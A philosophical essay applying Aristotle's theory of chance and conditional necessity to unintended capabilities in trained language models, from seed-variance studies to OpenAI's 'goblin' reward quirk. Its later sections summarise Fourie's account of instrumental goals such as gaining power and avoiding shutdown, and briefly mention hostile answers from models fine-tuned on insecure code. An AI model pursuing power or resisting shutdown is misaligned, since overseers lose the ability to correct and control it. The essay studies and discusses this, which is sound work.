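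The widest class includes all recipes of a kind, such as those for all large language models trained on web text. If most of those models solved anagrams, one developer's choices would not best explain why hers did. Aristotle says in *Physics* II.3 that we should assign generic effects to generic causes, as we assign statues in general to sculptors and this statue to this sculptor. It is hard to decide which recipes belong to the kind. Adding a thousand tiny models would lower the share that solve anagrams without changing anything about the large ones.

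For most purposes, the best class to start with is training runs that use the same recipe with new seeds. These runs share everything the developers chose for a reason and differ in what they left to a random number generator. Applying this class to Aristotle's account is a reconstruction, but it follows his practice of describing the cause in the way that explains the effect.

### What happens when researchers repeat the training

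The classic experiment of this kind appears in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), by Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen. They took BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and fine-tuned it 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained model and used the same examples. They differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small final layer that classifies each pair of sentences.

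On new examples of the same sort, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and his colleagues then tested whether the models tracked who did what to whom. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, though the two sentences contain the same words. On items like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Every model learned the task it was trained on, but how it handled word order depended heavily on the random seed.

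A range doesn't show how many runs succeeded, which we would need to know for Aristotle's test. We would also need a pass mark. Fewer models will count as having the ability if they must get 60% of these items right than if they must get 30%. When results are spread out evenly, a count such as "2 runs in 20" may depend as much on the pass mark as on the training.

*Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes cases in which this problem is less serious. The researchers trained small networks of the type used in language models on sequences up to a certain length, then tested them on longer ones. Results from different random seeds tended to fall into two clusters, with runs either learning to handle longer sequences or largely failing to. The distribution of results changed gradually as the networks grew, but a graph with only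 one run at each size could show either a steady climb or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

The invented example works the same way. Training produced the ability more regularly in large models (95%) than in small ones (10%). If the developer had trained only one model of each size, the chance of getting a small model without the ability and a large one with it would have been 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%. She would then probably have wrongly concluded that the ability appears suddenly in large models.

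Larger networks do not necessarily acquire an ability more regularly. Zhao and her colleagues also report a case in which the share of successful runs fell as the networks grew, although the successful runs got better. In Aristotle's terms, the ability was becoming more of a chance outcome of the training.

Pretraining from scratch can vary less from seed to seed than the BERT results might suggest. In *PolyPythias* (2025), Oskar van der Wal, Pietro Lesci and colleagues trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (roughly, adjustable weights), with nine new seeds for each size. With the five original models, they had 50 runs. They compared the models' performance on standard tasks, their internal representations of language, and the phases they went through in training. Training mostly went the same way whatever the seed, though a few runs were outliers.

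These results don't conflict with McCoy's. He and his colleagues looked for a behaviour that their training data did little to determine, while PolyPythias mostly measures broader features of training. The same run can be typical in one respect and unusual in another, so networks can't be called regular or irregular in general. All of these models are small by current standards. Pretraining a leading commercial model costs too much for anyone to repeat it 20 times, so researchers usually have to use smaller experiments, or similar models from other companies, to infer whether one of its unintended capabilities is regular.

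### Why a surprising ability need not be chance

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) started the best-known debate about unexpected capabilities. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' trend. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

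Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. A sum counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right independently with probability *p*, it gets a whole four-digit answer right with probability *p*⁴. The last column of this table uses that formula to calculate *p* from the addition figures, but only as an illustration, since some of the sums have only three digits and real errors are not independent.

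| Parameters | Whole sums right | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 32% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 53% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 95% |

Accuracy per digit triples over the range, while accuracy on whole sums rises eightyfold. A researcher who had scored each digit separately would already have seen steady progress in the two smaller models.

Krakauer and colleagues note that other researchers doubt whether smoother scoring generally removes the jumps. Another explanation is that many of the abilities come from a more predictable improvement in larger models, which get better at learning from examples in the prompt and at following instructions.

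Whichever side is right about the graphs, a jump is not evidence of chance. Wei and his colleagues defined emergence by what people could have predicted from smaller models, whereas Aristotle's condition concerns how regularly a cause produces an effect. The 19 large models in the invented example would have surprised anyone who had seen only small ones, but their ability is regular. The surprise would wear off by the second or third large run, though the ability would still come about in the same way. Conversely, a developer who knows the 10% rate won't be surprised when about 2 of her next 20 small models can solve anagrams, but those models will still have the ability by chance.

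In *Physics* II.5, Aristotle says that luck seems inscrutable because the causes of a lucky outcome are indefinite. The man who got his money by luck, for example, might have come to see somebody, to avoid somebody or to watch a show. A capability that its developers can't explain, by contrast, may have a single cause that they haven't found yet.

More recent writers have tried to define emergence without relying on surprise. Krakauer and colleagues object that work on language models uses "emergence" for sudden jumps on a test, or simply for abilities that nobody explicitly trained. They would keep the word for cases where a network performs a task well and has also formed a new, simpler internal representation that it uses for the task, whether or not the ability appeared suddenly. They compare this to fluid dynamics, which predicts how water flows from properties such as pressure without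 following each molecule. By this standard, examining a network's internals gives better evidence of emergence than a graph of test scores. It would also help with Lennox's version of Aristotle's condition, because it might reveal why a training recipe leads to an ability.

Havlík is more willing to call the abilities emergent. He argues that they belong to the network as a whole and arise from the interaction of many simple parts, and that people disputing the scoring miss this. He also stresses how sensitive networks are to their starting weights, and compares them to the weather, where a tiny difference can change the forecast. But weather is also Aristotle's example of what happens for the most part, so this sensitivity need not make the abilities chance. A small disturbance can decide whether it rains in Athens on a given August day, yet August there is hot nearly every year. Similarly,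 a tiny change to one starting weight could alter almost every weight in the finished network without affecting whether it learns to add.

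## Luck, spontaneity and outcomes that merely look intended

For Aristotle, a chance outcome must be rare and also the sort of thing somebody might have aimed at. An eclipse during somebody's bath meets only the first condition, so it is not chance. He explains the second condition through a few very short stories.

### The market, the horse, the tripod and the stone

A man goes to the market to shop, runs into someone who owes him money, and gets it back. He would have gone there for the money if he had known he would meet his debtor. This familiar version of Aristotle's example combines the meeting at the market in *Physics* II.4 with the collection for the feast in II.5. Whether II.5 mentions a debtor depends on one Greek participle. In the text W. D. Ross printed, a debtor is collecting the contributions, but in the variant Grgić prefers, the lucky man is collecting them himself.

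In Aristotle's example, a man goes to the market to shop and happens to get paid while he is there. The money would have been worth the trip, but he did not go for that reason. His wish to shop explains why he was there, but it is only incidentally the cause of his getting paid, since any other errand there would have led to the same result.

In II.6 Aristotle adds cases in which nobody chooses anything. A horse escapes harm by leaving a place, though it did not leave for the sake of safety. A tripod falls and lands on its feet, ready to serve as a seat. A stone falls and hits a man, and somebody could have dropped it to hit him, but nobody did. Aristotle concludes that an outcome is spontaneous when it is the kind of thing that can come about for the sake of something, it does not come about for the sake of what actually results, and its cause is external. "External" replaces the "incidental"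 of II.5. The two terms fit together in the market example, where the debtor's presence was external to everything that moved the man to go.

Aristotle also derives *automaton* (spontaneity) from *matēn* ("in vain"). If a man takes a walk to move his bowels and they do not move, he has walked in vain. In spontaneity, conversely, a result occurs although the action was not done for its sake. The comparison is still useful, although the etymology is apparently false, as Massie concedes in *The Irony of Chance*.

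Masi (2024), in *The Distinction between Chance and Fortune. Arist. Phys. II.6*, argues that Aristotle only wants to show that spontaneity is a wider term than luck, so his examples can mix nature with human purposes. Many interpreters instead expect II.6 to describe a purely natural kind of chance, in contrast to human luck, and find that the examples don't fit neatly, since one of them involves a tripod, a piece of furniture. Masi's reading suits neural networks well because training also mixes nature with human purposes.

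Luck also requires an agent capable of choice. Aristotle says that lifeless things, lower animals and children cannot do anything by luck because they cannot form a deliberate intention. Translators differ on the chooser's role. In Hardie and Gaye's version, a lucky outcome is due to agents who can choose. In *Three Notes on the Distinction Between Chance and Luck*, Nieto (2003) has such outcomes come about "to those having choice", which is closer to the Greek and seems to include things that merely happen to a person. But Aristotle's reason for excluding animals concerns what they can *do* by luck, so the chooser probably has to be acting, not just being hit by a falling stone.

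### What "for the sake of something" can mean

Aristotle says that chance outcomes are "for the sake of something", but also that they do not come about for the sake of what results. Linne's *Aristotelian Chance* lists the claims from which James Lennox generates the puzzle. Whatever might have been due to thought or nature is for the sake of something. Chance events might have been due to thought or nature, so they too are for the sake of something. But it is unclear what they are for the sake of, since the man did not go to the market for the money.

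The ancient commentator Porphyry answered that the man went to shop, since human actions normally have a goal and a lucky action keeps the one it started with. Grgić objects that this concedes the point to people who deny luck, because a shopping trip has a definite cause, the wish to shop. Lennox also has a counterexample, which *Aristotelian Chance* retells. A man who is forced to be somewhere, with no purpose of his own, is lucky if he meets the woman of his dreams there.

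Lennox and Lindsay Judson follow another ancient commentator, Simplicius, and take the phrase to mean that the trip *might have been* for the sake of the money. Their best evidence is that Aristotle speaks of things that "might be done" as an outcome of thought or nature. Grgić thinks that this wording only leaves open how the outcome came about. On his view the trip *is* for the sake of the money, since it achieved one of the man's goals, even though it did not *come about* for the sake of the money. You can see that someone's goal has been met before you know whether he planned it.

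One could also say that the trip was for the sake of the man, because he benefited. Aristotle distinguishes a goal from a beneficiary elsewhere (in medicine, health is the goal and the patient is the beneficiary), but Grgić does not find this distinction in II.4–6.

Linne reports that James Allen, who wrote the chapter on chance in *Aristotle's Physics*, a collection edited by Mariska Leunissen, points to an awkward passage in the *Posterior Analytics*. Aristotle says there that nothing that is by chance comes to be for the sake of something. Iván de los Ríos cites passages from six of Aristotle's works on the same point. Taken literally, the statement means that a chance outcome has no purpose, whether it does good, harm or nothing much. Chance would then differ from plain coincidence only in that its outcome is something one could aim at.

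Massie leaves the tension unresolved and calls chance a "parody of teleology" (teleology is explanation by purposes). A parody has to resemble its original while remaining visibly different, so the outcome must be capable of being intended and must look intended, without having been intended. He retells an old story that illustrates this. An oracle tells a man that a falling roof will kill him, so he moves outdoors, where an eagle drops a tortoise on his head, and the shell counts as the tortoise's roof.

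For a useful outcome these readings mostly agree. They come apart over harmful outcomes and useless ones, as the table shows. (Working out the consequences is partly reconstruction.)

| "For the sake of something" refers to | Harmful outcome | Outcome useful to nobody |
|---|---|---|
| The goal the action started with | Chance, if there was such a goal | Also chance |
| A goal it might have had | Chance, if somebody could have wanted the harm | Chance only if somebody could have wanted it |
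| Somebody's benefit | Chance only for a person who gains by it | Not chance |
| A goal it achieved | Needs separate treatment as bad luck | Mere coincidence |
| A goal it appears to have | Chance, if it looks aimed | Chance only if it looks aimed |

The reading in the first row counts too many events as chance. If a man takes a bath to get clean and an eclipse happens at the same time, the eclipse would count as chance unless some further condition excluded it.

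Scholars have had more trouble with harmful outcomes. Since the nineteenth century, several have complained that Aristotle's account leaves no room for bad luck, because nobody would go to the market in order to be killed. Grgić replies with the example of a man who goes shopping and dies when bandits shoot him by accident. The man made the trip for a purpose, and his wish to shop explains his death no better than any other errand would, so the cause is indefinite, as Aristotle's account of luck requires. But here Grgić relies on the man's original goal, after rejecting that approach for good luck. His reply would also apply to a man who meets an acquaintance he doesn't care about, unless we add that the outcome has to matter to him.

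The reading that Lennox and Judson defend handles harm more simply, provided that the possible purpose can be anybody's. An enemy might want a stone to hit the victim on the head, and this is how Aristotle himself explains why the stone fell spontaneously. The reading also gives a sensible answer for a tripod that lands upright in an empty room, where nobody is there to sit on it. Its weakness is that somebody could want almost any outcome. Grgić admits that a person might even take baths for the sake of eclipses, if that were part of his life project.

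Some limit based on ordinary human interests therefore seems necessary. Dudley (2023) provides one in *Chance in the Metaphysics, Physics and Ethics of Aristotle*, where he describes a chance event as unusual and as appearing significant to the human pursuit of a goal. With that limit, the "might have been" reading is the most practical one for machine learning, because we can ask whether a developer, a user or an attacker could reasonably have trained a network to get any given unintended outcome.

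### Nature, art and the remaining cell

Monte Johnson also places the causes of chance in a wider scheme, which sorts causes by whether the source of the change is inside or outside the thing that changes, and by whether the cause is proper or incidental.

| | Proper cause | Incidental cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal** | Nature | ? |
| **External** | Art | Luck and spontaneity |

Johnson's example is a sick person who needs warmth and could regain the same health in three ways. The body may recover by itself, which is nature. A doctor may warm the patient by rubbing, which is art. Or the weather may turn warm and have the same effect as the doctor's rubbing, in which case the patient was lucky.

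If Aristotle's account is applied to neural networks, an ability that developers trained for falls under art. Anagram-solving, which 2 of 20 small models acquired without anyone intending it, would fall under luck and spontaneity, because it came from the developer's procedure but was incidental to it.

Johnson doesn't name the top right-hand cell, but Aristotle discusses it at the end of II.6 (197b32–37). He says that when something comes to be contrary to nature, we attribute it to spontaneity rather than luck. He adds that it strictly differs from spontaneity too, because its cause is internal, while the cause of the spontaneous is external.

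Aristotle gives no example, and commentators have disagreed about what he had in mind. Thomas Aquinas and Albert the Great thought of a child born with six fingers. Their Latin translation had inserted the word "difference", so they took the sentence to contrast luck with spontaneity and gave spontaneity an internal cause. Nieto points out that this contradicts the definition Aristotle had stated a few lines before. Albert was uneasy about the example and preferred to say that an excess of matter gave the *occasion* for a sixth finger. By an occasion he meant a deficiency in the proper cause, like the missing pilot in Aristotle's shipwreck, and not an incidental cause.

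Ross rejected the sixth finger as an example because, he argued, a spontaneous outcome resembles the achievement of an end, and a deformity is a failure of nature to reach one. He thought Aristotle meant spontaneous generation, the ancient belief that some living things arise without seed from matter such as rotting earth or dew. The result looks like normal reproduction, and the cause is internal because such matter has some power to start the change itself. Ross also gave the example of an illness that cures itself. Nieto accepts that the case Aristotle describes falls outside spontaneity proper but returns to deformities, arguing that bad luck is also the reverse of reaching an end and still counts as luck. Johnson lists plants and insects that arise without sexual reproduction among the products of *external* incidental causes, which is a problem for Ross's reading because that reading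 depends on the cause being internal.

Ross better explains why people would call such a case spontaneous, but "contrary to nature" sounds much more like a description of a sixth finger. The passage is too short to settle the question.

Whether a trained network could ever belong in this cell depends on what we count as inside the network. In ordinary pretraining, the source of change is external, because a procedure outside the network changes its weights in response to text that people wrote. The source is less clearly external when developers train a model on its own earlier outputs, because the model then produces part of what changes it.

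### Whose luck a training outcome is

When the man at the market gets his money, it is good luck for him and, as Johnson notes, bad luck for the debtor. So when we call an outcome lucky, we have to say for whom, and in machine learning there are at least three candidates.

The concept of luck applies easily to developers, who deliberate, start a training run for a reason, and can get more or less from it than they aimed at. Grgić adds that a person need not recognise his luck at the time. Someone may see that he was lucky to meet a friend only after learning what friendship is worth. Similarly, a developer may realise months later that a run gave her something she can use.

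The training procedure, by contrast, makes no choices and has no stake in how the run turns out. Its results can be at most spontaneous, like the landing of the tripod, when considered apart from the people who started the run.

Whether a model can choose is disputed. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes choice as a deliberate desire for something in our power, so a chooser must deliberate and want something. Current models write out plans and compare options before they act, which at least resembles deliberation. People who think a desire is just a stable tendency to bring something about will probably say that models have desires too, while those who think wanting requires feeling will disagree. The cases Aristotle himself excludes are little help because they lack deliberation rather than desire. An animal, for example, has desires but does not deliberate about them.

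A network with random weights cannot choose on anyone's view, so whatever early pretraining produces is not the network's luck. Whether a network can choose is open to dispute only in later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning on a model that can already reason in words.

Protarchus said that the stones of an altar are fortunate because people honour them but tread on other stones. Aristotle treats this as a metaphor, since stones cannot choose, but he allows that luck can affect such things when someone handling them does something to them by luck. If a company trained twenty models from different seeds, released one and deleted the rest, the released model would be fortunate in the way the altar stones are.

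### A unit that tracked sentiment

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) describe one of the best-known surprises in the early history of language models. At OpenAI, they trained a network on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews to process text one byte (roughly one character) at a time and predict the next byte. The network had a single layer of 4,096 units, each holding a number that changed as the network processed the text. The reviews were not labelled as favourable or unfavourable.

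The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to separate positive from negative text using those 4,096 numbers, with a penalty that pushes the classifier to ignore irrelevant units. Among the units that contributed most, they found one that tracked sentiment almost by itself. On film reviews from the website IMDB, a cut-off on this one unit classified 92.30% correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. The unit also influenced what the network wrote. When the researchers fixed its value at 1, the network produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and when they fixed it at −1, the network mostly produced complaints.

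The researchers sought this ability, so it does not meet Aristotle's second condition. They had picked sentiment analysis as their target and chosen product reviews as training text for that reason. The results fit that choice, since the network beat earlier methods on two collections of reviews but not on two other text-classification tests.

Radford and colleagues had not aimed to find sentiment concentrated in a single unit. This result meets the first two conditions, because someone building a tool to write reviews could well want a single control for the reviews' mood. The third condition is harder to judge. A reviewer's mood helps to predict the next words, so it is no great coincidence that the network tracked it, but prediction doesn't obviously require storing that information in one unit rather than fifty. The paper reports one large training run, which took about a month. If training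 runs with new random seeds usually concentrated sentiment in one unit too, the result would be too regular to count as chance.

If the unit arose by luck, the luck was the researchers' and not the network's. But whether they found it by luck is a separate question. They were examining the classifier to learn why it needed so few labelled examples, and the unit explained why. The man who found treasure while digging a hole for a plant was luckier, because he was not looking for anything in the ground.

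### Goblins

Unlike the sentiment unit, which was useful, the habit described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) was mostly a nuisance. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The creatures usually appeared in metaphors. By GPT-5.4 the habit was much more noticeable, and OpenAI looked for the cause.

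ChatGPT users could then choose a "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic. Nerdy answers were 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per answer as the rest. OpenAI then compared answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same training tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with the creatures. The company says it didn't know it was rewarding them.

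Nobody at OpenAI intended the references to goblins, but a writer of comic fantasy might have, so they barely meet the first condition on the "might have been" reading. They would also meet it on Massie's reading, because a word that keeps turning up in unrelated answers looks like a joke somebody planted. If chance requires a beneficiary, most of the references don't count as chance, though OpenAI admits that some people found them delightful.

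The reward is an incidental cause of the goblins only if we describe it as a reward for a playful style, which does not explain why the creature was a goblin rather than some other creature. If we describe it as a reward that scores goblins higher, it explains the choice, and we would expect goblins in Nerdy answers. They look less like the falling tripod once we know how the scoring worked.

The goblin mentions that appeared without the Nerdy setting are a better candidate for chance. OpenAI applied the reward only in the Nerdy condition, but as mentions rose there, they rose by nearly the same proportion elsewhere. The company thinks the habit transferred and was then strengthened by a loop in which rewarded answers contained the word, some of the model's answers became examples for later fine-tuning, and that training made the word more likely still. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data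 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and the investigation found that the model also overused raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI was investigating its own product, and it presents the transfer as suggested by the evidence, not proven.

If the loop worked as OpenAI describes, part of the cause was by then inside the line of models, since the model's own outputs were helping to train it. That is as close as a documented case comes to the unnamed cell of Johnson's grid. The goblins also resemble Albert's sixth finger, in that both are a surplus that the material made possible. The parallel is loose, because people at OpenAI still decided to reuse those outputs, and a language model has no nature in Aristotle's sense that a goblin could be contrary to.

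OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training too early to benefit, so the developers added an instruction to Codex, the company's coding tool. Willison (2026) reproduces it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction. If a programmer runs that command to get a goblin and then gets one, the outcome is not luck, because he intended it.

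## Capabilities that the training objective selects or requires

OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins because answers that mentioned them scored well, and training strengthened whatever scored well. In *Physics* II.8, Aristotle considers a roughly similar, earlier theory that the useful parts of animals came about by coincidence and lasted because they happened to work. He connects it with Empedocles, a philosopher of the fifth century BC.

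### Teeth by coincidence

The case for the idea starts with rain, which falls because moisture rises, cools and turns into water. Rain makes the corn grow, but it does not fall for that purpose, just as it does not fall in order to ruin corn left on the threshing-floor. Perhaps front teeth likewise come up sharp and molars broad by necessity, and it is a coincidence that sharp teeth tear food and broad ones grind it. In Aristotle's report of the theory, animals whose parts all happened to fit together survived, and the others perished, like the "man-faced ox-progeny" that Empedocles described.

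Aristotle replies in four steps:

1. Teeth and other natural things come about in the same way always or for the most part.
2. Nothing that results from luck or spontaneity is that regular.
3. Things are either the result of coincidence or for an end.
4. Teeth are therefore for an end.

The claim that things are either coincidental or for an end is too strong. Aristotle says in II.5 that some events are for the sake of something and others are not. The claim also implies that winter rain, his example of something that is not coincidental, falls for a purpose, which some scholars accept. A more cautious version would apply only to things that are both regular and useful, such as teeth.

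Natural selection is a counterexample even to that version. Animals differ slightly from their parents, for reasons unrelated to what would be useful to them. Wolves with slightly better teeth leave more offspring, which inherit those teeth, and after enough generations nearly every wolf has sharp front teeth. The teeth spread because they cut well, so this is no coincidence, yet nothing aimed at sharp teeth. Many philosophers today would still say that the teeth are for cutting, because cutting explains why wolves have them. Aristotle could say the same, but he would mean that the wolf's nature is directed at that end, not that selection produced the teeth.

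Empedocles, at least as Aristotle presents him, explains why badly formed creatures died out, but not why the survivors' young have the same teeth as their parents. Aristotle raises this problem when he objects that, on such a view, anything at all might come from a given seed. Modern evolutionary theory includes inheritance as well as selection, so it can explain the resemblance.

### Training compared with selection

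Pretraining adjusts a single network, using the gradient to find the direction in which the error falls fastest. This differs from the selection Empedocles describes, in which many fully formed animals arise and the unfit ones perish.

A blind version of pretraining would nudge all the weights at random and keep the nudge if the error fell. Very small nudges would reduce the error about half the time, but progress would be slow. In a network with *n* weights, typically only about 1/√*n* of a random nudge points in the best direction. With a billion weights that is about 1/32,000, so a gradient step of the same length makes tens of thousands of times as much progress.

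However, the gradient is directed only at lowering the error, not at producing addition. A mechanism for addition grows stronger because it lowers the error on text containing sums, much as sharp teeth spread because they cut food. Training is closer to Darwin's account than to Empedocles's in that a mechanism's effect on the error explains why the finished network has it.

Reinforcement learning is even closer to natural selection, because it strengthens the more successful of several varied answers. The closest match to Empedocles' account is a developer who trains 20 small models and keeps the 2 that can solve anagrams. She sorts finished products, as he imagined nature doing, but she does it on purpose, so choosing those two models is part of her art.

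Selection also preserves traits that never helped. The thumping noise of a heart, for example, has survived only because it comes with pumping blood. The hostile answers of the models fine-tuned on insecure code seem like the noise. The training examples contained no questions about ruling the world, so hostile answers to such questions cannot have lowered the training error. Claude's way of adding is more like the pumping, since adding correctly helps a network predict sums better.

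### What a saw needs

Some capabilities may be even more closely connected to the objective, because no network could reach a low error without them. Aristotle calls this connection conditional, or hypothetical, necessity. In II.9, he describes people who explain a wall by saying that heavy stones naturally sink to the bottom and light timber stays on top. He agrees that a wall requires such materials, but he thinks the explanation should start from the wall's purpose, which is shelter.

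Aristotle's own example is a saw, which must be made of iron to do its job. Sawing is a certain kind of dividing, which needs teeth of a certain kind, and such teeth need iron. The end makes the material necessary. There has to be iron if there is to be a saw, but a lump of iron doesn't have to become one.

A saw does not strictly have to be made of iron, since Egyptian carpenters sawed wood with copper and bronze. It has to be harder than the wood, and iron was the best hard material that Aristotle's smiths had. A claim of conditional necessity is therefore safer when it describes the requirement generally. For example, it is fairly safe to say that a network must have some way of adding to predict sums well, unless the sums are few enough to memorise. It would be rash to say that the network must use Claude's two parallel paths, since the column method would also work. In *Physics* II.7,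 Aristotle lists "this must be so if that is to be so" separately from "it is better thus", and the two paths fit the second description at most.

Conditional necessity also doesn't explain how the required thing comes about. A saw is hard because a smith who understood sawing chose iron. Nobody makes that choice for a network, so an explanation of its capabilities must cover both what low error requires and how training produces it.

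### Picking up a task from the prompt

A language model given the lines "sea: mer", "bread: pain" and "house:" will probably continue with "maison", the French for "house", even though the prompt never mentions French or translation. Researchers call this in-context learning, a term that *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning* (2025) credits to Tom Brown and his colleagues, who introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020.

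The model's weights don't change when this happens. Only the network's intermediate numbers change as it processes the prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares the examples in the prompt to temporary training data. The transformer, the type of network behind most language models, is well suited to using them because its attention mechanism compares each word or word fragment with the earlier ones, weights them by relevance, and combines the information they carry. By the time the model reaches "house:", it can draw on the two earlier pairs.

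Training a network to predict the next word rewards it for using earlier parts of a document as evidence about later parts, although the objective doesn't specify this ability. A page that began in French will usually continue in French, and a list of capitals will usually continue with another capital, so a network that uses such evidence predicts the next word better than one that doesn't.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, study a version simple enough to calculate. Each training sequence consists of balls drawn from one urn, each returned before the next draw, and the network has to predict the next ball. They compare the network with two ideal predictors. A *memorising predictor* is given the mixture of balls in every urn used in training and uses the draws to calculate which urn they probably came from. A *generalising predictor*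 treats any mixture as possible and estimates the mixture from the draws.

Suppose the balls are red or blue and training used only two urns, one 80% red and one 20% red. After 8 reds in 10 draws, the mostly red urn is 4,096 times as likely as the other, so the memorising predictor gives red a probability of 80%. The generalising predictor uses the formula (reds + 1) ÷ (draws + 2), which gives 9/12, or 75%. Now suppose the balls come from a new urn that is 60% red, and 6 of the first 10 are red. The memorising predictor still assigns odds of 16 to 1 to the 80% urn, so it gives red a probability of about 76%. The generalising predictor gives 7/12, or about 58%. The table shows each predictor's average error on the next ball, measured as in pretraining.

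| Predictor | Training urn, 80% red | New urn, 60% red |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the draws | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Memorising | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Generalising | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The memorising and generalising predictors both learn from the context, and on the training urns both do better than the predictor that ignores it. Learning from the context is conditionally necessary, because when training sequences come from different sources and the prompt is the only clue to which, no network can get close to the lowest possible error without using the prompt. But the objective doesn't require the network to handle *new* urns, and the memorising predictor does slightly better than the generalising one on the training urns.

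### Which data produce it

Wurgaft and colleagues therefore had to explain why networks ever learn to generalise. They trained transformers from scratch on three problems: the urns, fitting straight-line relationships between numbers, and matching items with labels. They varied the length of training and the number of distinct tasks (urns, in the first problem). With few tasks, the networks came to behave like the memorising predictor, and with many tasks like the generalising one. At intermediate numbers of tasks, the networks generalised first and then switched to memorising after more training. Earlier researchers had separately observed the effect of the number of tasks and the switch to memorising.

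The explanation is a tradeoff between error and complexity. A memorising strategy must store every task, so it becomes more complex as tasks are added, while the generalising strategy stays the same size. Networks tend to learn simpler solutions first, even when those solutions have somewhat higher error. As training continues, the small advantage of memorising adds up and can eventually outweigh its complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues used a formula with three adjustable numbers to predict the networks' outputs almost perfectly without looking at their weights, including under conditions they had not used to set those numbers. They also found that the switch to memorising came disproportionately later as the number of tasks rose.

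Other kinds of task diversity matter besides the number of tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used a different measure of diversity for transformers that learned linear functions. As diversity rose, the networks changed from a solution that worked only for the kinds of task in the training data to one that worked for the whole range of possible tasks. Similar changes occurred with non-linear functions.

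More variety in the training data does not always help. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) develops a theory in which data with heavier tails, where unusual tasks are less rare, help a model identify its current task, especially when conditions have shifted since training. In the same theory, heavier tails make the model generalise worse when training data are limited. No mixture of data prepares a network for every task, and *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the tasks people set a model cannot be totally unrelated to those in its pretraining.

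These results give in-context learning a fairly clear place in Aristotle's scheme. The general ability isn't due to chance, because it arises regularly under conditions that researchers can state in advance. The ability to handle new tasks is necessary only when a network has too many tasks to memorise efficiently, much as a saw needs to be iron only when no better material is available. It can also disappear with longer training, so training hardly aims at it for its own sake. Most of the evidence comes from small networks and artificial tasks, but web text is extremely varied, which would explain why commercial models have the ability. Developers have known about it since GPT-3 and now build products around it, so in recent models it is no longer unintended, although it arises in the same way as before.

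### Fourie on instrumental goals

Fourie uses conditional necessity to explain behaviour that would be less welcome, the pursuit of instrumental goals. These are intermediate aims that would help an AI system achieve almost any final goal. The usual examples are acquiring resources, gaining power and avoiding shutdown. He says that empirical evidence for them is limited, and he asks what kind of thing they would be.

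His argument begins with the difference between natural things and artefacts. An oak grows and reproduces because of what it is, but a bed is for sleeping because people make and use it for that. AI systems are artefacts, so their ends come from outside, through training, deployment and use. They also have many levels. Hardware is the matter for a computing system, which is the matter for a trained model, which is the matter for a service that a company sells. People can impose different ends at each level, and these ends may conflict.

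Imposing an end makes certain conditions necessary, even if nobody asked for them. A bed, for example, has to be stable and roughly level. If training rewards a system for planning far ahead and a company deploys it where resources are scarce, the system may need to acquire more resources, although no designer told it to. Fourie calls this the ordinary operation of hypothetical necessity rather than a malfunction.

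He argues that other instrumental goals arise by chance. The training data, a user's request and a limit in the infrastructure may combine in a way that nobody foresaw, or two systems may interact although neither was designed to deal with the other.

He concludes that developers cannot remove either kind of instrumental goal as they would a software bug. Some follow from the system's ends and surroundings, and the rest come from more combinations of circumstances than anyone can anticipate. He argues that developers should manage these goals by choosing ends, constraints and environments so that whatever the ends require remains safe. He suggests that in the short term they might shorten the period over which a system plans. He adds that managing these goals does not mean accepting harmful behaviour.

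### Two steps that need repair

Fourie holds that proper causation, in the strict sense, belongs to natural things. Fire rises because of what fire is, and wood bears weight because of what wood is. On his view, a bed's support for a sleeper has no such cause, because nothing in wood is directed at sleep. But the support is no accident either, so he places what artefacts do between the proper and the accidental and explains it by conditional necessity.

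But Aristotle's own example of a proper cause is the art of building, which causes a house, and an art is not a nature. Fourie could answer that he is discussing what a finished artefact does, whereas the builder explains how the house came to exist. That difference is real, but the bed's function still has a proper cause. The bed holds a sleeper because a joiner who knew what beds are for arranged the wood accordingly, and describing the joiner as someone with that knowledge explains the effect.

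If that is right, we don't need a middle region. The distinction between proper and incidental causes is about which description of a cause explains an effect, while conditional necessity is about what an end requires. A saw's hardness, for example, has a proper cause in the smith's art and is also necessary for sawing. This matters for AI because Fourie's scheme can put a capability that developers trained for in the same middle region as one they never considered. If an art can be a proper cause, we can say that in one model translation was the proper effect of the developers' skill and a tendency to collect passwords was not.

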